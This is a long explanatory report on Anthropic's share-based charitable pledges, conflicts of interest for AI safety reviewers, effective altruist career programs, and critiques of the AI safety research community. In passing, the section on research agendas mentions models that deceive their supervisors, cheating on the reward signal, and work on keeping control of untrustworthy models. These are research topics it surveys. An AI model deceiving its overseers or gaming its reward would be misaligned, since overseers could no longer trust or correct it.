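Anthropic contributed 846.8 million shares to the Public Benefit Fund, or 5 percent of its stock, counting all the shares it might have to issue. Its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price of $83, which puts the first threshold at $124.50 a share. By early December the price was within 3 percent of that threshold. Crossing it would allow the board to add shares worth about $42 billion.

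About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a share-donation program. For each share pledged, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if the employee is newer. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and would draw $53 billion in matching shares, or 2.3 for each share pledged. If that is right, nearly two-thirds of the pledged shares qualify for the higher match. Anthropic's S-1 reserved more than 550 million shares for matching pledges made before September 30, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which is consistent with the estimate.

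Anthropic's seven founders hold roughly 1.69 billion shares and have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. The company's S-1 describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not yet decided when to give, how much or to whom.

TechCrunch's widely repeated total of $156 billion covers the first two channels, valued at about $95 a share, and excludes the founders. The shares closed at $121.04 on December 3, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Just Got More Good News. Is the AI Stock a Buy?* (2026). The table uses that closing price and derives the numbers of staff shares and matching shares from TechCrunch's dollar estimates.

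| Source | Shares | Value at $83 | Value at $121.04 | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | $102 billion | Anthropic |
| Staff pledges | About 242 million | $20 billion | $29 billion | Each employee |
| Company match | About 558 million | $46 billion | $68 billion | Each employee, if the match follows the gift |
| Founders' pledges | About 1.35 billion | $112 billion | $164 billion | Each founder |

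At the December price, TechCrunch's figure of $156 billion rises to about $199 billion, and the founders' pledges bring the total to $363 billion. Together, these shares make up about 18 percent of the company, close to the "roughly 20 percent" for public purposes reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

Very little of this has reached a charity. Most shareholders have agreed to a lockup, which bars them from selling for up to 180 days after the listing, and many employees can't give away most of their shares before spring 2027. The founders' lockup lasts up to a year, though part of their stock may be released after about 180 days. Employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which a donor recommends grants over time, but these have no annual payout requirement, so the money could stay there for years. In the AP report,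 the historian Benjamin Soskis expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

### Who controls the money and who may receive it

News reports often link the whole sum to effective altruism. For instance, *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, an article on the Swedish site Dagens PS, attributes the expected boom in charity to the founders' ties to the movement. The available information about the recipients doesn't support the idea that all the money will go to the movement's causes.

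Anthropic controls the Public Benefit Fund, whose shares it moved into a wholly owned limited liability company. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic explains that it chose this structure over a charity so that it could switch between different forms of giving. A private foundation in the United States must generally pay out about 5 percent of its assets each year, or some $5 billion for a fund this size, and must publish its grants, while a limited liability company has neither duty. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, and has promised to say more about its governance later.

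Anthropic's board decides whether the fund gets more shares. A separate trust, chaired by Neil "Buddy" Shah, can elect most of the board, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shah is a global health leader who once worked at GiveWell, so effective altruism has a thin connection to the fund.

The company says the fund might, for example, help workers who lose out to AI. The fund may also make large gifts to established nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. In Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their*, Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, recommends existing nonprofits that already do well, but he found the plan too abstract to say much about. Elon Musk suggested giving the shares directly to the public.

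The company's first gifts since its listing plans became public have been quite ordinary. In November it pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, the charity GLIDE and a firefighters' toy drive. None of this money came from the Public Benefit Fund. At least one founder will also give to Trump Accounts, a savings program for American children, according to the US Treasury secretary, though few effective altruists would have made that program a top priority.

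The movement probably has the most influence on staff pledges. TechCrunch concluded from interviews with employees and institutions that this money would probably go to groups linked to effective altruism and AI safety. Takvim reports that employees have invited charity representatives to the company's offices and that animal welfare is one of the employees' main interests.

Few of Anthropic's staff are known effective altruists, however. Just over 60 current and former employees have taken the 10% Pledge, according to the Financial Times, as cited by Dagens PS. Even if all of them still worked there, they would be about 1 percent of the 5,300 staff. About half the staff take part in the donation program. Early employees tend to own more shares and get the higher match, so the pledgers' share of the money is probably much larger than 1 percent, though nobody outside the company can say how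 large.

Staff pledges and the match make up about $97 billion, or 27 percent of the total. If even a tenth of that went to EA-linked groups, it would exceed the roughly $8 billion that, by the AP's count, Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. Effective altruists have good reason to prepare for a large increase in funding, even though most of the promised total may go elsewhere. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has already arranged investment to supply more of the $15 phones that recipients use to receive the money.

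### When donors profit from the company under review

Some of the groups likely to benefit test Anthropic's models or judge its safety claims. Anthropic's revised safety policy, issued in February 2026, recommends that AI companies commission independent reviews and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the revision, acknowledged that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for potential reviewers.

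A charity can depend on a company's share price without owning any shares. Suppose an employee plans to give 100,000 shares to a testing group and the company will match them three to one. At the December price, the group can expect $48 million. If it publishes a finding that cuts the price by 10 percent before the transfer, it loses nearly $5 million. It also risks annoying its donors, who would lose money on the shares they keep.

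The group could remove the first problem by selling shares immediately and planning its budget without counting on future gifts. It could also limit how much of its income comes from staff of the companies it reviews, and publish the amount. These measures would cost it some money, which is easier to accept when other funders are willing to make up the loss. Avoiding donors from Anthropic altogether might leave reviewers dependent on fees from AI companies, which is a more direct conflict of interest.

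Donors can also take precautions. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. The nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

Critics expect the bias to affect which groups get funded. Transformer says that Evitable, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI will probably receive little of the Anthropic money, and quotes one forum user's prediction that donors in the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organization because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

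Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that Kaufman and Longview have donated to its publisher, Tarbell. These ties are a reason for caution about its account of where donors might turn for advice, which features Coefficient Giving and Longview. They are less of a reason to doubt the criticism, since Transformer printed an accusation against Coefficient Giving.

Donors may also decline to fund a pause because they think it would fail or would let less careful companies take the lead. Karnofsky argues for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down. Someone who owns no shares could sincerely hold that view, but it also serves the financial interest of Anthropic employees, and no one can tell from a list of grants which reason was decisive. Jaan Tallinn is a partial counterexample, since he led Anthropic's first large funding round but also supports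 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A few donors like him could keep such small groups going, but they would have to give far more to match what Anthropic's staff can spend on other approaches.

The founders could reduce their own conflict of interest by keeping their promises early, since they would have less to lose from a harsh safety review after giving away most of their shares. They would not have to give up power. Together the seven hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder questions, and Sataua reports that each can keep a say in how to cast them after giving away up to 98 percent of the shares they held at the listing.

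## Career advice and the supply of people to AI safety

Donations to AI safety from Anthropic's staff and founders, however large, will achieve little unless capable people want the jobs they fund. Effective altruists have been recruiting such people for over a decade. 80,000 Hours gives them career advice, while courses, fellowships and shared offices, many with EA-linked funding, train them and introduce them to employers.

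### How the advice works

80,000 Hours tells people to choose a pressing problem, find out what kind of work it lacks most, and then weigh how good they would be at that work and what skills it would give them. It also tells them to count only the difference they themselves would make.

Leila, a hypothetical graduate with a statistics degree, once spent a summer in a legislator's office. She compares problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness and chooses AI risk. Someone who doubted that AI safety work achieves much could follow the same steps and choose malaria control.

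80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* suggests that AI safety is shorter of fieldbuilders, who recruit and train people and set up the institutions they need, than of researchers. Most newcomers want to be researchers, and this is Leila's first idea too. The article cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will go through AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and only about 300 through fellowships for other kinds of work. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a round of its fellowship, but when it advertised for someone to help run the fellowship, only a few qualified people responded.

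Leila then tests her fit by taking a part-time course and trying a small research project. She finds that she is a competent researcher, a good explainer and a passable organizer. The scores in the table are all invented, with 100 points representing a good year's work by a junior researcher.

| Job | Leila's work in a year | The runner-up's work | Difference she makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher at a testing lab | 100 | 95 | 5 |
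| Policy analyst who can check technical claims | 90 | 55 | 35 |
| Manager of a training program | 80 | 40 | 40 |

Leila would add most by managing the training program, even though she would be better at research. But 80,000 Hours concedes that fieldbuilding experience counts for less with employers outside AI safety, and that it is easier to move from research or policy into fieldbuilding than the reverse. She takes the policy job, which adds almost as much and leaves her more options.

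The runner-up's score matters most in this table, and Leila knows the least about it. She can ask employers how hard a post is to fill, as 80,000 Hours does. 80,000 Hours reports broad agreement among the field's leaders that many people in research and policy should switch to fieldbuilding. But leaders who are trying to hire have a reason to say so, and 80,000 Hours is itself a fieldbuilding organization.

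The advice also goes out of date as people follow it. In 2015 Todd thought AI safety needed researchers more than money. Funders then paid for research fellowships, and by 2026 junior researchers were probably the easiest people in the field to find. A student who starts a four-year doctorate because researchers are scarce may finish after the shortage has ended.

### 80,000 Hours turns to AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016 but kept publishing articles and interviews about many others. In March 2025 it decided to put its new effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. According to *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it did so mainly because its staff thought that leading companies might plausibly build AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would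 have predicted five years earlier, and that people had done fairly little to reduce the risks. The version posted on the EA Forum adds that governments had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI, so people who entered the field soon could still influence them.

How much changed depended on what it cost each team to cover other causes:

- The website stopped taking on most new articles unrelated to AGI. Older ones stayed online, but in less prominent places.
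- The podcast had covered a wide variety of subjects and had to narrow. *80 000 Hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, a critical forum post, puts the planned share of AGI material at roughly 80 percent of new podcasts and other content.
- The advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk, so their work changed less.
- The job board went on listing other jobs, since an extra listing costs little, but set a higher bar for them.

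80,000 Hours counted pandemics and nuclear weapons as relevant where AI makes them more dangerous. It also kept its general career guide, which it was about to publish as a book. It did not claim that everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

Many forum members were unhappy. One, Rocky, was excited about the new work but wanted 80,000 Hours to do it under a new name and keep at least a lean version of the old service. Rocky thought smaller groups could not quickly replace a career service with thirteen years of refinement and community trust. Rocky also argued that if AGI was only five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear weapons and pandemics to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed the forecast.

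80,000 Hours replied that a second website would not settle what its existing staff should work on, and that the current site didn't convey how urgent the staff thought AI was. It admitted that with a narrower focus it might lose some of its traditional audience, and could even have less effect on AI. Someone who comes for advice on global health may later become interested in AI, but only if the site has something for her when she arrives.

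In the critical forum post, a newcomer accepted that the change might be justified but objected that the community had been given too little say. Another forum member, untanglerfish, wanted 80,000 Hours to promise to return to its broader work if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated sum or models failed a chosen benchmark by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong but did not name any in its announcement, which made the strategy harder to judge later.

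Others accused 80,000 Hours of declaring the comparison of causes finished. Arden Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, replied that people and organizations have always had to aim at some intermediate outcome to do good. That is true of GiveWell, for example, which doesn't reconsider animal welfare each time it evaluates a malaria charity. But people came to 80,000 Hours for help choosing a problem, and it now offers less of that help to anyone who disagrees with its forecast. It refers people with other priorities to groups such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers.

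In 2026, 80,000 Hours still puts AI first. It ranks fieldbuilding among the most important careers for reducing catastrophic risk from AI and recommends it even to people who could get good research or policy jobs.

### The route into the field

Most newcomers start with a student group or an online course. Kairos trains students to run AI safety groups at their universities. BlueDot Impact started in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge. By November 2026, BlueDot had trained over 10,000 people, mostly through free online courses, and had a staff of 20.

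The next step is often a short, intensive, in-person course. ML4Good (2026), which runs such courses, looks for applicants who have taken a BlueDot or university course and want to move to a fellowship, a job or a project of their own. ARENA's five-week course in London teaches programmers and scientists the engineering skills that safety research requires. MATS then pairs fellows with an experienced researcher for about three months, and other fellowships prepare people for policy jobs.

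Contacts matter at every stage. The Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Global conferences let newcomers arrange private meetings with researchers and employers. Shared offices such as Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) put trainees next to people already working in the field. ARENA holds its course at LISA, and its 2026 participants rated the value of being there 9.4 out of 10, higher than the course itself. Many said they learned most about the field over lunch and dinner.

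The programs report their results in different ways.

| Program | People counted | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 alignment course | 342 offered places | 123 later worked about full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start | About £440 per student |
| AI Safety Camp, three online camps | 101 participants tracked | 8 plausibly changed course towards AI safety | About $12,000–$30,000 per added researcher |
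| MATS, first four programs | 72 who answered a survey | 78 percent did alignment research | $27,000 per fellow in 2026 for stipend and computing, plus housing, meals and travel |
| ARENA, May–June 2026 | 26 who finished | 6 had full-time AI safety jobs to go to | Travel and housing, with no stipend |

The costs cover different things, so they are not comparable. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* gives a cost per student that implies a total of about £150,000 for the course, or £1,400 for each of the 105 additional people who were later in the field. BlueDot has since grown much larger. It has raised $71 million, about $7,100 for each person it has trained, though this includes $12.6 million it has given away in grants and presumably some money for future growth.

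ARENA considers itself among the most cost-effective technical programs because it pays no stipends. If Coefficient Giving's 2025 grant of £845,790 paid for three rounds of about 30 people, each place cost about £9,400.

### Who would have come anyway

Six of ARENA's 26 participants had jobs in AI safety when the course ended. According to ARENA (2026), all six had received their offers before it began, so none of those jobs can be credited to the course. Eight participants had worked or done research in AI safety before the course, and ARENA had selected all 26 from 571 applicants.

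The course was still useful. Participants' average confidence that they could build one standard kind of learning program rose from 3.3 to 7.9 out of 10. They thought learning the whole curriculum alone would have taken 9.6 weeks on average, so by their estimate the course saved them an average of more than a month each, or over two years of work across the group. Two participants also got into hiring processes as a direct result of attending.

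BlueDot tried to estimate how many people it had added to the field by comparing what participants said in 2024 with the career plans in their applications. It concluded that 20 of the 123 would not otherwise have been working on AI safety, and that it had helped the other 85 newcomers get there sooner or do better work. On that estimate, each person it added cost about £7,500, over five times the cost per newcomer.

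80,000 Hours applies similar reasoning to BlueDot. It says nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni have full-time AI safety jobs, and calculates that if the courses made each of them about 10 percent more likely to enter the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. Using BlueDot's own figure for 2022, 20 out of 123, the total would be about 160. The calculation is reasonable for one program, but the same person may take a BlueDot course, attend ARENA and then join MATS. If each program claims a share of her career without allowing for the others, the shares can add up to more than one career.

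Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, made a more careful estimate for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams for a few weeks. They checked the records of 101 participants and found 21 who had published on AI only after the camp. Removing those with earlier experience in AI or related fields left eight who had plausibly changed direction. They put the rate at 5 to 10 percent, with 70 percent confidence.

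The camp's organizers had commissioned the assessment, and Arb's directors were camp alumni, a conflict of interest that the assessment disclosed. Four of the 24 people who answered a survey called the camp pivotal, but in the assessment's more pessimistic estimate, which assumes that nobody who ignored the survey would have said so, the rate falls to 1.6 percent. At that rate and the camp's proposed budgets, each added researcher would cost between $37,500 and $187,500, compared with the roughly $80,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund paid to support an existing researcher for a year.

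The MATS (2024) survey has a similar gap, because fewer than half of the alumni replied. The true share of alumni doing alignment research could be anywhere from 36 to 90 percent, depending on how many of those who didn't reply were doing it. The 78 percent of respondents counted as doing alignment research includes 49 percent who were working or interning on alignment and 29 percent who were independent researchers. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found it too stressful to live on short-term grants.

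*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* avoids missing replies by looking up more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships. About 80 percent were still working in AI safety, and over 10 percent had gone on to another fellowship. This is good evidence that people stay in the field, but it doesn't show how many would have entered without a fellowship, which the study left for later.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) argues that placement rates can't show whether they do. It quotes Jamie Bernardi, who once ran BlueDot's courses, as saying that people enrol because the topic already interests them, so "you'll never know the counterfactual". This is too pessimistic, because a programme with far more good applicants than places could draw lots among finalists it rates about equally, then compare the winners' careers with the losers'.

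One round of ARENA would be too small for such a test. Suppose it drew 30 people by lottery from 60 finalists, and two years later half the winners and 30 percent of the losers worked in AI safety. The standard error of that 20-point difference would be about 12 points, so chance could easily explain it. Combining five rounds would bring the standard error below 6 points. The test should also capture what the losers might do instead, such as getting into MATS or teaching themselves.

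### How large the field is

A few dozen people worked full-time on reducing the risks from advanced AI in 2017. One analyst estimated 400 in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Of those 1,100, roughly 600 did technical work and 500 worked on governance, advocacy and other non-technical tasks.

The count misses academics who do similar research under another name. It lists ten technical staff at one Berkeley research centre, but a member of the centre said it had nearly twice as many. The count also overcounts in places, such as a Cambridge institute listed with 25 people, where someone who works there thought only about a quarter of the work concerned very capable AI. No comparable count for 2026 seems to exist.

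The number of BlueDot alumni also suggests that the count of 1,100 is too low or out of date. If nearly 1,000 alumni had full-time AI safety jobs by 2026, they would make up about 90 percent of the field, which is hard to believe. Either the field is much larger, or BlueDot uses a broader definition of an AI safety job.

The 2,000 research fellows expected in 2026 are more than three times the number of technical workers in the 2025 count. If 80 percent of them found technical jobs, as the record of earlier fellowships might suggest, the technical workforce would have to more than triple in about a year. The real number of newcomers is smaller, because some fellows already work in the field and some will take a second fellowship. Still, a placement rate from the years when MATS had a few dozen fellows may not hold for students now. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*,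 Ryan Kidd (2023) reported the complaint that programs like his were producing more aspiring researchers than there were jobs. He called it a real and important concern, and replied in part that some alumni's projects were attracting their own funding.

### Whether to join an AI company

Some of the best-paid jobs open to these trainees are at the companies that build the most capable systems, and BlueDot lists Anthropic and Google DeepMind first among its alumni's employers. People who favour joining argue that the companies will fill the jobs anyway, and that it is better to fill them with people who worry about catastrophe. An employee can test a model before its release, argue for a delay, or warn outsiders. One MATS graduate was about to join Anthropic to study models that researchers deliberately give dangerous traits, and hoped the results would inform safety policies there and elsewhere.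 The graduate also wanted savings and experience at a leading company.

Opponents reply that such people help the companies move faster. Kidd's list of complaints about training programs includes the charge that they supply the AI race with people who end up making systems more capable. ARENA says it selects people likely to pursue safety, but that the skills it teaches apply equally to general AI development.

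The MATS survey offers a little evidence about how often trainees go on to work on AI capabilities. One respondent, or 1.4 percent, reported doing so. A correction put the total at three alumni, two of whom worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its knowledge and ability. The rate is low, but it depends on how people label their own jobs, and the same work can count as safety or as product development.

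The replaceability argument applies to both the harm and the benefit of taking a job at an AI company. If the runner-up would do 90 percent as much of everything, the applicant adds a tenth of the benefit and a tenth of the harm. But she can easily apply the argument only to the harm, reasoning that the company would hire someone else to speed up AI development but that her safety work would not happen without her. To claim more of the benefit, she has to explain why the runner-up would be just as good at building the product but much worse at making it safe. That may be true on a team that tests for dangerous abilities, where a less worried employee might miss things or keep quiet, but it is hard to believe on a pretraining team.

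Influence also takes time to acquire. A new engineer at Anthropic will rarely decide whether a model is released, while a senior manager might. But by the time employees become senior, they have spent years among colleagues who think the company is doing good, and they probably own shares that would lose value if the company slowed down. The people with the most influence may therefore be the least likely to use it against the company's interests.

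80,000 Hours recognizes the danger in its 2025 announcement, which gives working at an AI company as an example of a role where people can do a lot of accidental harm. It says people in such roles need to keep applying effective altruist ideas and stay "steadfastly pointed at having a positive impact". Someone whose judgment has shifted with her income may sincerely believe she is still doing this, so the advice would be safer with a check that doesn't depend on how she feels at the time.

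A team's work probably matters more than which company it belongs to. In one review of 80,000 Hours' listings, nearly half of the AI company jobs required information security skills. An engineer who stops thieves from copying a dangerous model does little to make the next one more capable. If Leila received such an offer, she could write down beforehand what would make her resign, such as the release of a model that had failed its safety tests, and give the list to a friend outside the industry. She could also sell her shares as soon as the rules allowed, so that resigning would cost her less.

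## What the research community studies, and what critics say it leaves out

The people whom effective altruists recruited into AI safety brought ideas about which problems matter and what counts as a good argument. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began studying those ideas in 2022. Ahmed explained in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, that they started with the grants of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and looked at who was doing the work. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they concluded that several overlapping communities, drawn together by effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk, had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community".

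An epistemic community is a group whose members share values and methods of producing knowledge. Heart specialists would qualify, since they want patients to live longer and agree that a large trial is better evidence than an anecdote. The term is neutral. Governments rely on such groups for advice, and ANU RegNet's *AI governance and epistemic community theory* suggests that a refined version of the theory could help policymakers decide when to defer to experts on AI.

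### Where the community forms its views

Ahmed and colleagues examined four places in which members recruit one another and produce knowledge:

- Career advice and web forums. Advisers steer students towards the field, and members post research that others build on quickly, without peer review.
- Forecasting. Members estimate when very capable AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and the estimates become reasons to work on it.
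- Research papers. Authors turn worries about future systems into technical problems.
- Prize competitions. Funders pay for work on questions they have chosen.

The Future Fund's contest, with its top prize of $1.5 million, is an example of the last. Few fields offer their critics so much money, which counts against the claim that the community is closed. But entrants had to address questions the fund had picked, so someone who thought biased hiring software was a more urgent problem had little they could submit.

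Ahmed told Overthink that newcomers tended to come from computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy and read the same books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. The community was not very big in 2022, but it had rich donors, plenty of volunteers and a strong sense of urgency. The study's main conclusion is that recruitment and research reinforce each other. A student joins a reading group, takes career advice, gets a job at an AI company and then writes forum posts that new students read. Ahmed and colleagues expected the community's influence to outlast FTX's money because its members had spread through companies, universities and policy organizations.

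The study is a convincing account of how a community sustains itself. It is weaker evidence about AI safety research as a whole, because it started from an effective altruist funder's grants and so was bound to find effective altruists. It also set out to describe one community in depth and did not compare it with others. A comparison would have been useful, because academics in many fields also recruit through reading lists and friends.

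In the effective altruism movement's own 2024 survey, as quoted in the press, 68.8 percent of respondents were male, 75 percent were white, and the average age was 32.4. Respondents chose to take part, so they are probably more committed than the average follower, and many of them do not work on AI. They also support different causes, and in the 2017 survey extreme poverty still ranked well ahead of AI.

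### How a worry became a research agenda

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) connects it to Bostrom's philosophical question of how people could control a superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) lists it as one of five technical problems, along with harmful side effects, cheating on the reward signal, safe exploration, and coping with conditions unlike those in training.

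In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Amodei proposed a method called debate, in which a second system challenges a model's answer and a person who couldn't judge the answer alone judges the argument. It was hard to tell whether such methods worked, since nobody could check the answers of a system that surpassed every expert. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a solution called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than a layperson but worse than an expert. For example, a layperson might use debate to get sound medical advice from a model, and a doctor would then check the result. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and published the idea on a forum for alignment researchers. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, adopted it as a way to test oversight methods.

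People with ties to effective altruism contributed at several of these steps, so this is a fair example of the movement's influence. But companies also need scalable oversight to sell their products. When a customer asks a model for 5,000 lines of code, neither the customer nor the company that trained the model can check every line. Someone would probably have worked on the problem without Bostrom or Open Philanthropy, though perhaps later and with less attention to models that deceive their supervisors.

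Much other safety research owes little to the movement. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, most of them from peer-reviewed venues. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or unusual inputs that make a classifier fail. Others dealt with keeping robots within safe limits as they learn, defending image classifiers against inputs designed to fool them, or monitoring systems in use. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this work as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft and medicines safer. Their search ended in November 2023 and left out the forums, and its terms included "robust", which favours engineering papers. Even with these limits, the review shows that effective altruists did not invent the whole field.

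*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a later count, defined safety more narrowly, as work on highly capable systems. It used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and 2,182 papers met the definition. Of these, 35 percent were on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), 19 percent on red-teaming (attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and 18 percent on training for better behaviour. Only 28 papers were mainly about deception, keeping control of an untrustworthy model, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

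That number is surprisingly small for topics that dominate the public argument. Effective altruists have probably had less effect on academic research than their critics suppose, and the work on these topics probably appears mostly in company reports and on forums, which Silva didn't count. The movement's habits also affect which contributions earn respect. *AI safety undervalues founders*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that effective altruists and rationalists admire the lone technical genius more than the person who builds an organization.

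### The harms that critics want studied

Before ChatGPT made AI safety famous, researchers in AI ethics had spent years documenting harm from systems already in use. Face recognition had led to wrongful arrests, hiring software had favoured men from elite universities, and a health algorithm had referred too few Black patients for extra care. Ethics researchers usually look for the cause in how an institution builds and uses a system, whereas safety researchers more often look for a flaw in the model.

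Many critics think that worry about extinction diverts money, talent and attention from people whom AI is hurting now. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that big companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, asks "safety for whom?" and recalls that Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, asked whether it is not existential for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs.

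Silva quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who gave a common answer to such questions when he said that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". He is right that extinction would be worse, but effective altruists' own method requires an estimate of what more work would achieve, as well as of the problem's scale. If a month's work would stop a hospital from overlooking sick patients, and nobody can say what a month's work on preventing extinction would achieve, scale alone isn't enough to choose between them.

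Silva makes a sharper criticism of how safety researchers measure success. About 94 percent of safety papers used automated metrics. About 1 percent included human studies, compared with 10.5 percent of ethics papers. Only 11 percent of safety abstracts mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of ethics abstracts.

These habits can hide damage caused by safety measures. Several papers in Silva's collection found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave better, harmed users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. An engineer who measures only how much abuse a filter blocks won't notice that it also silences people who have abused no one. This is a failure of safety work, but the papers presented it as a matter of ethics.

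Silva found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities in the abstract. This striking result is less informative than it looks, because Silva's definitions put most research on social bias in language models in the ethics category. A better test is to ignore the categories and look at the words in each abstract. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety.

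Ethics research also has gaps. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 27 were mainly about surveillance and policing and 58 about labour, including data labelling, for a combined 2 percent. Concern about extinction can't be the main reason these subjects get so little attention, because ethics researchers work on present harms. Some engineers also find ethicists' recommendations too vague to use. For example, a programmer can't tell from a demand for justice what to change in a training run. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument.

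### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, make a more radical criticism. They group seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Silva's summary of their 2024 paper, they see these movements as a second wave of eugenics, the project of improving humanity by controlling who reproduces. They argue that the movements inherited the eugenicists' beliefs about IQ and that most supporters dream of creating a superior intelligence. In their account, the movements also promise a utopia and threaten an apocalypse, and fear of the apocalypse drives people to build the technology first.

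Critics can cite *Superintelligence*, which discusses selecting embryos for intelligence, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which notes that LessWrong, the rationalist forum, hosts posts on "techno-eugenics" alongside alignment research. Some people who feared dangerous AI did go on to found companies that build it.

The argument is weaker as a reason to dismiss the research. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistical idea of correlation, were eugenicists, and epidemiologists still use correlation to study racism. An idea's history can be a good reason to look for hidden assumptions in it, but those assumptions then have to be tested. One assumption worth testing is that intelligence is a single quantity that a machine could increase almost without limit. Many arguments about superintelligence rely on something like this, and critics can dispute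 it without appealing to the history of eugenics.

The acronym also groups people who want opposite things. It can cover a transhumanist who hopes to merge with machines, a campaigner who wants AI development halted and a donor who buys malaria nets. Silva argues that the movements' conception of humanity leaves out Black people. This claim is hard to reconcile with effective altruists' global health work, since most of the children whom malaria nets protect live in Africa. It is a fairer complaint about AI safety research, where harm to one group rarely counts as a catastrophe. Existential risk by definition concerns humanity as a whole, so a researcher who studies only that will overlook a disaster that ruins the lives of one minority.

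### Whether one kind of harm crowds out the other

Conference papers provide a partial test of the distraction argument. If work on extinction displaces work on present harms, ethics research should have shrunk as safety research grew. Where Silva doesn't report a percentage, the one in the table is the count divided by the number of accepted papers.

| Papers at ten conferences | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
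| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| AI safety | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| AI ethics | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Ethics papers focused on race | 17 (0.2%) | 69 (0.3%) |

Ethics papers almost quadrupled in number, and papers on race grew slightly faster. The share of ethics papers that appeared at the field's own conferences fell from 40 percent in 2020–22 to 32 percent in 2023–25, so ethics researchers weren't driven back to those conferences. But at the big machine learning and language conferences, ethics fell to 4.2 percent of papers in 2025, while safety reached 6.4 percent.

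So safety research grew mostly alongside ethics research rather than by displacing it. We can't tell from the counts how much faster ethics would have grown if some students had not chosen safety. The counts also leave out money, jobs and political attention, for which the distraction argument may be stronger. If a minister has one hour for AI this month, any time she spends on safety leaves less for ethics. Whether philanthropic money for safety would otherwise have gone to ethics depends on the donor. Someone who gives because she fears extinction would probably have funded work on pandemics or malaria instead, not audits of hiring software.

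Company spending is harder to judge. Lazar and Nelson showed that companies cut trust and safety teams while investing in AI safety, but they might have made those cuts anyway to save money. Silva notes that most companies' frameworks for handling severe risks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but set no threshold for racial discrimination. This affects which tests the companies build, though they can deal with discrimination under other policies.

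### A small world with little outside checking

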